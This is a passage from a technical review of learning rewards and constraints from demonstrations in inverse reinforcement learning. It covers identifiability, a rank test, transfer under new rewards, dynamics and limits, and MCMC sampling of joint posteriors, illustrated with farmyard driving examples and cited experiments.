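The probability that the cap binds is therefore 1.451 / (1.451 + 0.667), or 0.69. If d can be as large as 8, the two products become 1.725ε and 0.333ε, and the probability is 0.84. In general, if d can be as large as D, the odds that the cap binds are 0.75 × (D − 1.10).

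| Largest d considered | Cap binds, before any data | Cap binds, after unlimited data | Mean of d after unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 7.9 |

Watching the driver forever would change the probability of a binding cap by at most about 0.03, while the choice of D changes it from 0.40 to 0.92. The mean of d roughly doubles each time D doubles. The probability of a binding cap also depends on the prior on the cap, and falls from 0.69 to 0.42 if there is an even chance that the farmer has set no cap.

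The data still rule out every d below 1.10 and every cap below 0.75. A different share could have been more informative. With D at 4, a share of 0.98 would have cut the probability of a binding cap to about 0.10, because hardly any driver in that range wants to cross more often than that. But no share could have raised the probability above 0.69. Anyone who reports a posterior from a ridge like this should report it under several priors, because a single number mostly reflects the choice of D.

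An anchor action doesn't help here. The long route's reward is already fixed at 0, and the whole L remains.

### A rank test to run before inference

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give a test for whether a given class of rewards avoids the problem. Write the reward as a weighted sum of features and put the features in a matrix Φ, with one column per feature and one row for each combination of state and action. Put everything that could be confused with a reward in another matrix, Ξ, which has one column per state for potential shaping and one column for each constraint cost. If

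rank[Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ,

then exactly one reward in the class fits a Boltzmann demonstrator's behaviour. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns, so the test asks whether some mix of features can imitate a mix of shaping and constraint costs. It needs the features, the transition probabilities and the constraint costs, but no demonstrations, so it costs little to run first.

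The capped yard fails the test because its only reward feature and its constraint cost are both "crosses the grass". Φ has rank 1 and Ξ has rank 2, but together they have rank 2 rather than 3. Any model that allows the same quantity in both the reward and the constraint fails in the same way.

The test can pass in a yard with three routes: 100 metres across the grass, 200 metres along the track, or 350 metres round the back of the barn. The reward has one feature, metres driven, and the constraint cost is again crossing the grass. The three columns are now (100, 200, 350) for the feature, (1, 1, 1) for shaping and (1, 0, 0) for the constraint cost. These are independent, so the test passes. The driver's choices between the track and the back road show how much they mind distance, which predicts how often they would cross the grass without a cap. If they cross less often than that, the cap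 must be binding. Adding dislike of grass as a second reward feature makes the test fail again, because four columns with three entries each cannot be independent.

When the constraints are unknown, the learner can give Ξ a column for every constraint cost it considers possible. Any two rewards that fit the behaviour then differ only by shaping and by multiples of those candidates, whatever the limits are. If the test passes, the learner can identify the reward without knowing which candidates apply. If the candidates are also independent of each other and of shaping, the learner can work out which limits bind and at what level. For a slack limit it learns only a lower bound. With n states and m actions in each, the reward features and candidate constraints together can number at most n(m − 1).

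The test can fail even when the reward is unique, although passing it guarantees uniqueness. It treats every constraint as binding and ignores that the extra rewards extend in only one direction. If the farmer is known to allow crossing on 95% of mornings and the driver crosses on 88%, the cap is slack and d is exactly 2, even though the test fails. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the test is also difficult to use in practice because it requires knowing the transition probabilities and the constraints.

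### Transfer to new conditions

If a robot only has to repeat the driver's behaviour in the same yard under the same limit, any reward on the ridge works. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that a learned reward gives the right behaviour under all small changes to the transition probabilities and all changes to the limits only if it matches the true reward up to a constant, not just up to shaping.

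The charges that cancel the bonus at the farm gate depend on how likely each action originally was to lead there. If ice makes the van slide back to the gate more often, the old charges no longer cancel the bonus, and a robot that learned the shaped reward has a reason to go to the gate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct two sets of transition probabilities, both arbitrarily close to the original, such that only constant shifts of the reward are harmless under both. So when there is more than one state, a learner can guarantee this kind of transfer only if it restricts the class of rewards it considers.

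They tested this on a 6-by-6 grid. Each move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a random neighbouring cell. Two cells carry a reward of 0.5, and the demonstrator may spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangular areas. A class of rewards with a feature for each of the 20 cells on the edge of the grid passes the rank test. A class with a feature for all 36 cells fails because it can represent both a constant reward and the constraint costs themselves, either of which would be enough to fail.

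The learner was given the demonstrator's exact long-run behaviour, so none of the errors below come from a shortage of data. The behaviour columns give the summed difference (at most 2) between the robot's μ and the correct μ.

| Features | Are the limits given to the learner? | Behaviour error, same limits | Behaviour error, limits lifted | Value lost, limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 edge cells | Yes | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
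| All 36 cells | Yes | below 0.00001 | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| 20 edge cells | No | 0.095 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| All 36 cells | No | 0.0093 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

In the last row, the learner has 36 features and no knowledge of the limits, so it can imitate the demonstrator closely by assigning low reward to the restricted areas. When the limits are removed, it still avoids those areas and does worse than any other version. A good fit to the demonstrations is therefore very weak evidence that the learned reward is right.

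In the second row, the algorithm started with all weights at zero and happened to end near the true reward. This doesn't show that failing the rank test is harmless. By the theorem, if a limit binds, the learner could add any amount of reward to the restricted area and still fit the data.

A further experiment used the 36-feature class and between 10 and 10,000 simulated trajectories, with a bound on the size of the weights. The learned reward came much closer to the true one when the bound applied to the sum of the weights' absolute values than when it applied to the sum of their squares. Bounding the absolute values favours rewards concentrated in a few cells, so it acted as a prior that happened to suit this problem, where the true reward sits in just two cells.

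### How much the ambiguity matters for a given use

Recent work on reward learning has moved from testing whether the data determine a unique reward to measuring how much loss the ambiguity could cause. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the data and treat it as the true one. They suggest choosing the output with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit. They call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the intended use. If it is too large, the learner needs more evidence or must accept weaker guarantees.

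Their method extends naturally to the L-shaped ridge. Take D to be 4.

- To predict how often the driver will cross under the present cap, every pair on the ridge gives 3/4, so the worst-case error is zero.
- To predict how often the driver would cross with no cap, the answer lies between 0.75 and 0.98. Guessing 0.87 limits the error to about 0.12.
- To estimate d itself, the answer lies between 1.10 and 4, and the best guess can be wrong by 1.45.

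Raising D to 8 increases the last error to 3.45 but leaves the middle one at about 0.12, because a driver with d = 4 already crosses nearly every morning. The prior largely determined the probability of a binding cap, but it hardly affects the middle prediction. This is a good reason to decide how the posterior will be used before arguing about the prior.

Lazzati and Metelli prefer the worst case because they assume no probabilities over the rewards that fit. A learner with a joint posterior has such probabilities and can average over them. But along a ridge of pairs that fit the data equally well, their relative probabilities come from the prior, so the worst case is a useful check on the average. Planning under a constraint is one possible use of Lazzati and Metelli's framework, but the framework assumes the constraint is known.

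*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) considers the case without constraints. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, it proves that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The error in each direction is scaled by the curvature of the fitting objective, meaning how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move that way. Error in a direction where the fit doesn't worsen at all isn't counted, so the measured error can vanish while the reward remains undetermined.

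The same curvature provides a check after fitting, since the data cannot distinguish parameter values along a flat direction. This check is only local. The fit is flat in b on the upright arm of the L and flat in d on the other arm, so checking the curvature on one arm does not reveal the other. If the model left out the cap altogether, the check would find nonzero curvature at d = 1.10 and indicate no problem. Starting the fit from several points, some with a binding cap and some without, guards against missing an arm.

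In travel data, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a learned reward can also reflect constraints or travellers' beliefs if the model omits the states that would represent them. Two methods can then predict the same choices but classify different things as preferences and constraints. For instance, a model that doesn't record whether a household owns a car will attribute a strong dislike of driving to some people who don't have one.

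### States that no reward would make the demonstrator visit

Some parts of the yard can never appear in the data. In their 2026 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that if one Boltzmann demonstrator takes a trip with probability zero, so does every other, whatever their rewards. With finite rewards, a Boltzmann demonstrator has some chance of taking each action, so only the physical layout can rule a trip out. Rewards are therefore identifiable only up to shaping and arbitrary changes in unreachable states. If the yard contains a locked shed, any reward for being inside it and any rule about entering it will fit the data. The learner can find unreachable states in advance by tracing which states can be reached from the start.

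Hard constraints create more pairs that the data cannot tell apart. Suppose an unlocked shed stands in the middle of the grass. If the farmer has banned vehicles from the grass, no driver can reach the shed, so a ban on the grass alone predicts the same trips as a ban on both the grass and the shed. Two hard constraints that leave the same routes open have the same Z(w, C) for every w, so no data can separate them. If they leave different routes open and the looser one is true, a Boltzmann demonstrator will eventually take a route that the other forbids. If the stricter one is true, that route never appears, and its absence becomes stronger evidence for the stricter constraint as demonstrations accumulate. A learner can therefore group its candidate constraints by the routes they leave open and keep one from each group.

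"Eventually" may be a very long time, because a far corner of the yard may be open to everyone and still attract no one. Which corners could attract someone depends on the range of objectives that drivers might have. If an unconstrained driver would go to a corner on one trip in 10,000, a hundred trips that avoid it raise the odds that it is banned by only 1%. If the driver would go there on one trip in ten, the same hundred trips multiply those odds by about 38,000.

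## Deciding whether one combined reward is enough

A learner that cannot tell whether the demonstrator is forbidden to cross the grass or merely dislikes crossing it could learn one combined reward that penalises crossing, and a robot could then maximise that reward. Learning the reward and the constraint separately takes more computation and is useful only if it would change what the robot does. This depends on what changes between the demonstrations and the robot's own task, and on whether the constraint is hard or a budget.

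### The case for combining

Many methods for inferring constraints run three nested loops. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) formulates these loops as a game. The inner loop trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to maximise r − λc, where r is the known reward and c is the current guess at the constraint cost. The middle loop adjusts the multiplier λ until the policy stays within the limit. The outer loop changes c to penalise whatever the policy does more often than the demonstrator.

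*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) removes the middle loop. The game depends on λ and c only through their product. If every non-negative multiple of a candidate constraint cost is also a candidate, the learner can choose a larger c instead of a larger λ. The problem then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a learned penalty added to the known reward. Many earlier methods don't allow every multiple because their neural networks limit each state's constraint cost to between 0 and 1, so a cost of 0.7 can't be doubled.

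Hugessen and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots (Ant, Half Cheetah, Walker, Swimmer and Inverted Pendulum), mostly with part of the track off limits. The main baseline was MECL, a maximum-entropy method with all three loops, and the other was GACL, an earlier two-loop method. They scored each method on the reward it collected before the first violation and on the share of episodes with any violation. They then summarised each score across the five robots with four statistics, such as the mean and the median.

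Their plain two-loop version had a significantly lower violation rate than MECL on three of the four statistics, and usually a higher reward. An improved version was significantly better than MECL on all four reward statistics and three of the four violation statistics. Most of the improvement came from replacing a hard cap on the penalty with a term that pushes the penalty towards zero wherever the demonstrator goes. When 20%, 50% or 80% of the Half Cheetah demonstrations contained violations, the improved version and MECL both kept violations near zero, while GACL got no reward before its first violation.

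These results show that two loops can match three, but not that removing a loop caused the improvement. Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with a different algorithm from MECL's, and the three-loop method performed poorly when they tried it with their algorithm. Results also varied a lot between runs. On two of the five robots, the ranges for their method and MECL overlapped on both scores.

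Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two approaches in theory. They count queries to a simulator that returns the next state and the demonstrator's choice for any state and action. With S states, A actions, discount factor γ and target error ε, their upper bounds grow as

penalty added to the reward: SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

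separate constraint cost: SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²)

The second bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 when γ is 0.7 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. The extra queries go into estimating how much reward each untaken action would have brought, because an untaken action that would have earned more than the demonstrator's choice must break a constraint. The bound for constraint costs also grows when some action is only slightly better or worse than the demonstrator's choice. Both formulas are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the separate method needs more data, but the penalty did converge faster in the experiments of Yue and colleagues.

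Both papers assume that the learner knows r, so it can recover the penalty by subtracting r from the combined reward. If r is also unknown, the learner has only the combined reward, r − λc.

### What a fixed penalty can imitate

A large enough fixed penalty can replace a hard constraint. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) examines which values of a penalty p, subtracted from the reward on failure, make the best behaviour both safe and optimal under the constraint. For a perfect optimiser, a large enough finite p does this, according to *Viability of Future Actions* (2025). For an agent that chooses with some randomness, a larger p makes failure rarer but never impossible. For example, a Boltzmann driver who gains 2 by crossing the grass and incurs a penalty of 12 still crosses about once in 22,000 mornings.

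Budget constraints are harder to imitate with a reward. Lindner and colleagues prove that a reward inferred from a constrained demonstrator can have unsafe optimal policies, using an example with one state and two actions. To illustrate it, suppose a driver can take either of two tracks to a barn, and the farmer allows each track to be used on at most half of all mornings to spread the wear. The only permitted policy is to pick a track at random with equal chances. Inverse reinforcement learning must give both tracks the same reward, or the driver's random choice would not be optimal. But with equal rewards, taking the left track every morning is also optimal, even though it breaks the farmer's rule. Some constrained Markov decision processes have only randomised optimal policies, whereas an ordinary one always has an optimal policy that never randomises.

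This argument does not apply to hard constraints. Removing the forbidden actions leaves an ordinary decision process, which has a deterministic optimal policy. A large enough penalty makes taking any forbidden action worse than following that policy.

Even with a budget, the damage depends on how precisely the robot optimises. For the driver with the three-in-four cap, crossing has an inferred net value of 1.10. A Boltzmann robot with the driver's precision, β = 1, also crosses on 75% of mornings. With β = 2 it crosses on 90%, and a perfect optimiser crosses every morning. The combined reward therefore keeps the robot within the budget only if the robot is no more precise than the driver.

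*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with more than one state. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible of the rest in a third place between them. No fixed weighting of the three places guarantees this. Equal weights make every policy equally good, including staying in one region forever, and other weights favour policies that miss a requirement or waste time. The paper instead changes the weights while the agent runs, raising a region's weight when the agent has spent too little time there. The weights then act as a memory of past behaviour, and in the long run the agent meets both requirements with probability one. A robot can only do this if it knows the requirements separately from the reward.

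A designer could also penalise only the amount by which the expected total constraint cost exceeds its limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty, such as the squared excess, generally matches the constraint exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. Some penalties with a kink at the limit can be exact at a finite weight, under further conditions. Large weights can make training noisy and the resulting behaviour too cautious. The designer must already know the constraint cost and the limit, so this method doesn't help a learner that has only a combined reward.

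### When the reward changes

Kim and colleagues point out that a kitchen robot should not break a plate, whatever its task. But a penalty learned on one task may be too small for another, as the learned penalty for grass was when the track flooded.

Yue and colleagues give an example on a 2-by-5 grid where the direct route to a goal crosses a forbidden square. The goal is worth 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.7. With a penalty of 3 on the square, stepping into it is worth 1.9 and the detour is worth 2.4, so the robot takes the detour. They then raise the goal's value to 20 and make some moves slip at random. The forbidden step is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0, so the robot crosses the square. Doubling the goal's value alone would have caused this, because the detour would be worth only 4.8 without slipping. The penalty would have had to rise to about 5 to keep the robot out.

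The same pattern appeared in four 7-by-7 grids. Between learning and testing, the goal's reward rose from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the rate of random moves rose from 5% to 10%. The penalty led to violations in the new grids. With a separately learned constraint cost, violations fell to zero and the reward approached that of an expert who knew the constraints. On Half Cheetah, the test raised the reward by only 10% and added noise to the robot's observations. The penalty failed there too, and the separate constraint transferred better. Each of these experiments used only three random seeds.

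Separate constraints also did better with a budget. In one of the grids, Yue and colleagues raised the goal's reward in steps from 1 to 2 and changed nothing else. The penalty kept the robot within the budget for rewards up to 1.4 but failed from 1.6 onwards. The separate constraint cost worked at every reward value tested.

These results seem to contradict Hugessen and colleagues, who write that their simplification loses no transferability, but the two papers use the learned function differently. Yue and colleagues add the old penalty to the new reward. Hugessen and colleagues propose using the learned function as a constraint cost in the new task and finding a new multiplier for it. This is reasonable when r is known, but they did not test it on a new task. Under their proposal, the learner combines the reward and the constraint only during training and separates them again before use.

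When several demonstrators have different rewards, there may be no single penalty that explains all their behavior. Lindner and colleagues prove this with the same two-track yard. One driver values the tracks equally and the other prefers the right one by 1 point, but the farmer's limits force both to choose at random with equal chances. The penalty must be the same on both tracks to explain the first driver, but 1 point higher on the right track to explain the second. No penalty can therefore explain both drivers, even if the learner knows both rewards.

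The two drivers don't need to be perfect optimisers for this to happen. Suppose two Boltzmann drivers gain 2 and 4 by crossing, and both may cross on at most 75% of mornings. The first driver's behaviour implies a penalty of 0.90, and the second's implies 2.90. If the learner uses 0.90 for both, it predicts that the second driver crosses on 96% of mornings. If it uses 2.90 for both, it predicts that the first crosses on only 29%. But with a hard ban, one large penalty can explain both drivers' behaviour. The explanation is exact if they are perfect optimisers and approximate if they are Boltzmann.

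Lindner and colleagues also tested three ways of extracting a shared penalty with inverse reinforcement learning:

- averaging the rewards inferred from all the demonstrators
- learning a separate reward for each demonstrator plus one shared penalty
- learning only the shared penalty, with each demonstrator's true reward given

They used 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit ten of the cells, and repeated the test with 100 random seeds. None of the three produced safe policies, even on the original task, and they did worse with new goals or new dynamics. In a driving simulator, the inferred rewards usually prevented crashes, which also lower the driver's reward. But the resulting policies ignored speed limits and safe distances, where the constraint conflicts with the reward. Violations became much more frequent when the car had to drive straight on after learning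 from left and right turns.

The third method is the most informative because it was given the true rewards and still failed. Hugessen and colleagues had good results with a similar method, but they mostly used bans instead of budgets, and each robot had a single, fixed reward.

A separate constraint doesn't protect against everything, either. Yue and colleagues guarantee safety for a hard constraint only where breaking it would have been tempting in both the old and the new environment. If the farmer has also banned vehicles from a corner that no driver had a reason to visit, the robot would drive into that corner once a delivery point was added there.

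### When the dynamics change

New dynamics can also cause problems for separate constraints. Yue and colleagues give an example with a budget, simplified here by leaving out discounting. Entering a certain square has a true constraint cost of 1, and the limit is 0.8. The demonstrator never enters, which shows that entering would exceed the limit but not by how much, so the learner infers a cost of 0.85, which is enough to explain the behavior. In the new environment, the move into the square succeeds only 90% of the time. The expected total is then 0.765 under the inferred cost, which is within the limit, but 0.9 under the true cost, which exceeds it.

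A learned hard constraint is usually too strict instead. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that it covers both the places the demonstrator must avoid and every state from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid them. A driver with weak brakes never approaches the grass at high speed, so the learner learns that driving fast near the grass is forbidden. No demonstration by that driver can correct this, because the wider ban and the true one permit the same successful trips.

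Qadri and colleagues checked this with about 200 demonstrations from each of two simulated cars steering round a circular obstacle. The constraint learned from the agile car roughly matched the obstacle, while the one learned from the sluggish car was noticeably larger. An agile car given the sluggish car's constraint avoids states that are safe for it and may have no permitted route. The agile car's constraint works well for a sluggish car as long as the planner accounts for the slower steering. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids, but leave this for future work.

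### A decision rule

A new limit is the only change that a combined reward can sometimes handle. With a single budget, it lets the robot follow a tighter limit but not benefit from a looser one. In the earlier example, the driver may cross on 75% of mornings, and crossing has a net value of 1.10. If the farmer lowers the cap to 25%, a Boltzmann robot can add a further penalty of 2.20 and will then cross on exactly 25% of mornings, which is correct whether crossing was originally worth 2 or 4. If the farmer raises the cap to 90%, the robot still crosses on only 75% of mornings, while the driver would cross on 88% if crossing is worth 2 and on 90% if it is worth 4.

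Even tightening the budget requires the robot to know what the budget limits and to find the right extra penalty. Finding that penalty is easy with two routes but not in general. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) states that a penalty's weight has no straightforward relation to the resulting total, and that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the whole learning problem.

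| What changes | Hard constraint | Budget constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Combine, with a large penalty | Combine only if the robot is as imprecise as the demonstrator |
| The reward | Keep separate | Keep separate |
| The dynamics | Keep separate, and expect too much caution if the demonstrator's machine was less agile | Keep separate, and measure the constraint cost again |
| The limits | Keep separate if the ban may be lifted | Combine if the limit only gets tighter; otherwise keep separate |

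Under "Keep separate", the learner can keep the whole joint posterior over rewards and constraints instead of settling on one of each. Keeping the two separate is the safer default if nobody knows yet which row will apply. The learner can always calculate a combined reward from a reward, a constraint cost and a multiplier, but it cannot recover an unknown reward from the combination.

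## Drawing samples from the joint posterior

The two-route example has only eight pairs of dislike and ban, so a learner can calculate the probability of each one. On a 6-by-6 grid where any cell might be off limits, there are 2³⁶ possible sets of constraints, or about 69 billion, and each can be paired with any reward weights. A learner can't list all these pairs, but it can draw a sample in which pairs appear in proportion to their posterior probability. The share of sampled pairs that include a ban then estimates P(C = 1).

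The usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from some pair of reward and constraints, proposes a change, and accepts or rejects it by comparing the posterior probabilities of the old and new pairs. Repeating these steps produces a sequence of pairs called a chain. The comparison uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the learner never has to add up the probabilities of all the pairs.

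### Sampling constraints with a fixed reward

Papadimitriou and colleagues use this tool in Bayesian inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which keeps the nominal reward fixed. As Liu and colleagues describe it, each sample contains one penalty for entering constrained states and, for every state, an indicator that is 1 if the state is constrained and 0 if not. The prior is uniform over constraint sets and penalties.

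*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) describes one step of a closely related sampler. The sampler picks a feature at random, then either flips that feature's indicator or adds a small random amount to its penalty. If the data are at least as likely after the change, the sampler accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the change with probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one. This sampler learns from ranked demonstrations and can compute the likelihood directly, whereas the 2022 method has to solve a planning problem first, because the likelihood of a demonstration depends on what else the demonstrator could have done.

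Planning here means computing two quantities backwards from the end of the trip:

Q(s, a) = β r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the permitted actions a

The log-likelihood of a demonstration is the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over its steps, plus a constant. When every action has only one possible outcome, V at the starting state is log Z, so this is the same likelihood as before. If the penalty is finite, the planner subtracts it from r and still permits the action.

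Papadimitriou and colleagues report more accurate constraints than earlier methods, and safer policies as a result. Their method also works with partial trips, isolated state-action pairs, imperfect demonstrators and random outcomes. A hierarchical version saves computation by inferring constraints in separate parts of the environment and then combining them. The indicators seem to help too. In a navigation test by Papadimitriou and Brown, their sampler correctly identified which two of four features were constrained, while a version without indicators also penalized the unconstrained features.

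Liu and colleagues describe the 2022 method as using the posterior from one run as the prior for the next. This is valid only if each run uses new demonstrations. If a learner used the same ten farmyard detours in ten runs, it would count them as a hundred, and P(C = 1) would rise from 0.78 to 0.96.

Sampling works mainly for discrete states. For continuous states, Liu and colleagues describe a variational method, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. It gives each state-action pair a separate distribution over how permissible the action is, so it cannot express a dependence such as "one of these two patches is banned, but probably not both". According to *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), methods of this kind then return the mean constraint as a single estimate. To determine how a ban and a dislike depend on each other, a learner needs the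 posterior samples.

### Sampling the reward weights too

The other half of the joint sampler also exists. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample rewards for a Boltzmann demonstrator with no unknown constraints. A joint sampler can alternate between the two kinds of move:

1. Draw w from its prior and choose a constraint set C that no demonstration violates. Plan under (w, C) and compute the likelihood L = P(D | w, C).
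2. Propose new weights w′ by adding a small random change to w, drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero. Plan under (w′, C) and compute the new likelihood L′. Accept w′ with probability min(1, L′ P(w′, C) / (L P(w, C))). Otherwise keep w.
3. Pick one candidate constraint at random and add it to C, or remove it if it is already there. If a demonstration violates the new set, reject it without planning. Otherwise plan again and accept or reject by the same rule.
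4. Record the current pair, even if neither move was accepted.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then discard the early pairs, which still depend on the starting point.

Steps 2 to 4 make up one sweep. A run of 20,000 sweeps needs up to 40,000 rounds of planning, which take up the largest share of the computation. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) samples rewards together with "options", multi-step routines that the demonstrator might use. It shortens each round of planning by starting from the values that the previous round produced. Those values are often close to the new ones because a proposal usually changes little.

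In the two-route example with ten detours, the sampler always accepts a proposal to add the ban, because a ban makes the detours more likely and has an even prior. It accepts 83% of proposals to remove the ban when w is 6, 28% when w is 4, and almost none when w is 0 or 2. While the ban is in place, w moves freely among all four values, so the chain often reaches w = 6 and removes the ban from there. The chain spends 78% of its time with a ban, which is the correct proportion.

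### Why a chain can get stuck

The sampler does well here because bans and strong dislikes are both common in the prior. To get from "forbidden" to "disliked", the chain first adds the dislike and then removes the ban, so it passes through a reward-constraint pair that has both. If bans and strong dislikes were each rare in the prior, a pair with both would be rarer still, and the chain would make this switch less often.

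Suppose the driver either doesn't mind grass (w = 0) or dislikes it strongly (w = 6). Let a ban and a strong dislike have the same small prior probability, independently of each other. This is plausible for any one patch in a large yard. After ten detours, four pairs remain possible:

- "Forbidden": there is a ban and w is 0. This fits the detours perfectly and needs one rare thing to be true.
- "Disliked": there is no ban and w is 6. This fits almost as well and also needs one rare thing.
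- Both: this fits perfectly but needs two rare things.
- Neither: this needs nothing rare, but gives ten detours a probability of about six in ten billion.

A sampler that changes one unknown at a time can move from "forbidden" to "disliked" only through "both" or "neither", and it rejects nearly every proposed move to either of those states. The table assumes that each sweep proposes the other value of w and then the other value of C.

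| Prior probability of a ban, and of a strong dislike | Correct P(C = 1) | Average sweeps from "forbidden" to "disliked" | Chains that never switch in 1,000 sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.55 | 99 | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.55 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.55 | 9,500 | 90% |

In the last row, nine out of ten chains that start at "forbidden" give a ban a probability of 1 after 1,000 sweeps, while most chains that start at "disliked" give it a probability of 0. Each chain looks stable, so its output doesn't show that the correct probability is 0.55. Adding more detours doesn't help, because it makes "neither" even less likely and leaves "both" just as rare.

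Finite penalties cause the same trouble even if neither explanation is rare. Suppose breaking the rule incurs a penalty of 4 instead of being impossible, and the driver crosses on 12 mornings out of 100. Behaviour then depends only on the dislike plus the penalty, and a total of about 4 fits the data. A penalty with no dislike gives this total, and so does a dislike of 4 with no penalty. Removing the penalty without changing the dislike brings the total from 4 to 0 and makes the data 10⁶⁶ times less likely. Adding the penalty to a dislike of 4 brings the total to 8 and makes the data about 3 × 10¹⁵ times less likely. A sampler that can also adjust the size of the penalty can shrink it gradually while increasing the dislike, but only if the prior allows penalties close to zero.

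### Getting the chain to move

The most direct remedy is a paired move, which removes a ban and adds a dislike in one proposal, or does the reverse. In the rare-cause example, the sampler accepts the move from "forbidden" to "disliked" 83% of the time and always accepts the move back. These rates are the same in every row of the table, because the move replaces one rare cause with an equally rare one. With the penalty of 4, the move leaves the total unchanged, so only the prior affects whether the sampler accepts it.

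When w is continuous, the sampler can draw a random amount δ, remove the ban and raise w by δ. The reverse move adds the ban and lowers w by δ. If both directions draw δ from the same distribution and the sampler chooses them equally often, the acceptance rule from step 2 still applies. A paired move may also need to change several bans at once. If the driver avoids five patches of grass, a single dislike of grass can explain all five detours, but each ban covers only one patch. Replacing the dislike with one ban would leave four detours unexplained, so the sampler has to propose all five bans together.

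Another remedy is to sum out w. The learner chooses a grid of values for w and samples only C, using

P(C | D) ∝ Σ P(w, C) P(D | w, C), summed over the grid values of w.

The learner can then draw a w for each sampled C. In the last row of the table, summing out the weights raises the acceptance rate for removing the ban to 83%, because the sum already includes the possibility of a strong dislike. But every proposed C needs one round of planning for each grid point, so three weights with ten values each would take 1,000 rounds. With many weights, the learner can sum out only the weight on the disputed feature and sample the others.

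Tempering runs a second chain that gives the data less weight and occasionally swaps states with the main chain. The second chain raises the likelihood to the power 1/T, where T is a "temperature" above 1. In the last row of the table, T = 2.5 makes ten detours count as four. The second chain then spends about half its time at "neither" and easily passes through it between "forbidden" and "disliked". The main chain can reach the other explanation through a swap. If the main chain is at "forbidden" and the second is at "disliked", they swap with probability 0.90. Tempering no longer helps if the temperature is too high. At T = 10, the second chain spends more than 99% of its time at "neither", which the main chain almost never accepts.

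Starting chains from both explanations can reveal sticking, but it doesn't prevent it. If chains that start at "forbidden" and chains that start at "disliked" give different answers, at least some of them are stuck. Ten chains that all start at "forbidden" could agree with each other and all be wrong. Averaging stuck chains doesn't fix the estimate, because the average depends on where they started. Suppose a ban has a prior probability of 1 in 100,000 and a strong dislike 1 in 10,000. The correct P(C = 1) is then 0.11, but an equal mix of stuck chains gives about 0.5. It is therefore worth reporting how often each chain switched between explanations.

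Paired moves fix the problem with the least computation if the designer knows which penalty could stand in for which constraint. Summing out works well with one or two disputed weights. Tempering is more useful when nobody knows in advance which unknowns can replace each other. Starting from both explanations adds little computation and makes sense with any of these methods.

### Goals and constraints for each part of a task

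The subtask method of Park and colleagues changes goals and constraints together. It doesn't fix the number of subtasks in advance. Under a Dirichlet process prior, each step of the demonstration either joins an existing subtask, with a probability that grows with the subtask's size, or starts a new one. A parameter η controls how readily new subtasks appear.

The sampler alternates between two updates. First it reassigns steps to subtasks, given the current goals and constraints. Then it draws a new goal and set of constraints together for each subtask, so it doesn't have to change a goal while keeping the old constraints. It can still get stuck in one division of the demonstration into subtasks, because it updates the division separately from the goals and constraints.

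Park and colleagues keep the number of goal-constraint pairs manageable by taking goals only from states in the demonstration. For each subtask, they consider only two constraint sets, one containing every feature that stayed steady and one that is empty. They plan in advance for a grid of possible feature values, and the sampler looks up the nearest result. This makes each update fast but the likelihood approximate.

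In their main test, a simulated robot arm had to move a clamp along a pipe. Each learning method learned from one demonstration on a straight pipe and was then tested on four pipe shapes, with 100 random starting positions for each shape. All the methods used the same kind of trajectory optimiser to plan the final motion. The table shows successes out of 100, with two numbers where the results differed between a low and a high setting of η.

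| Method | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward designed by hand | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| Goals for each subtask, no constraints | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goals and constraints for each subtask | 100 | 100 | 97 and 98 | 95 and 98 |

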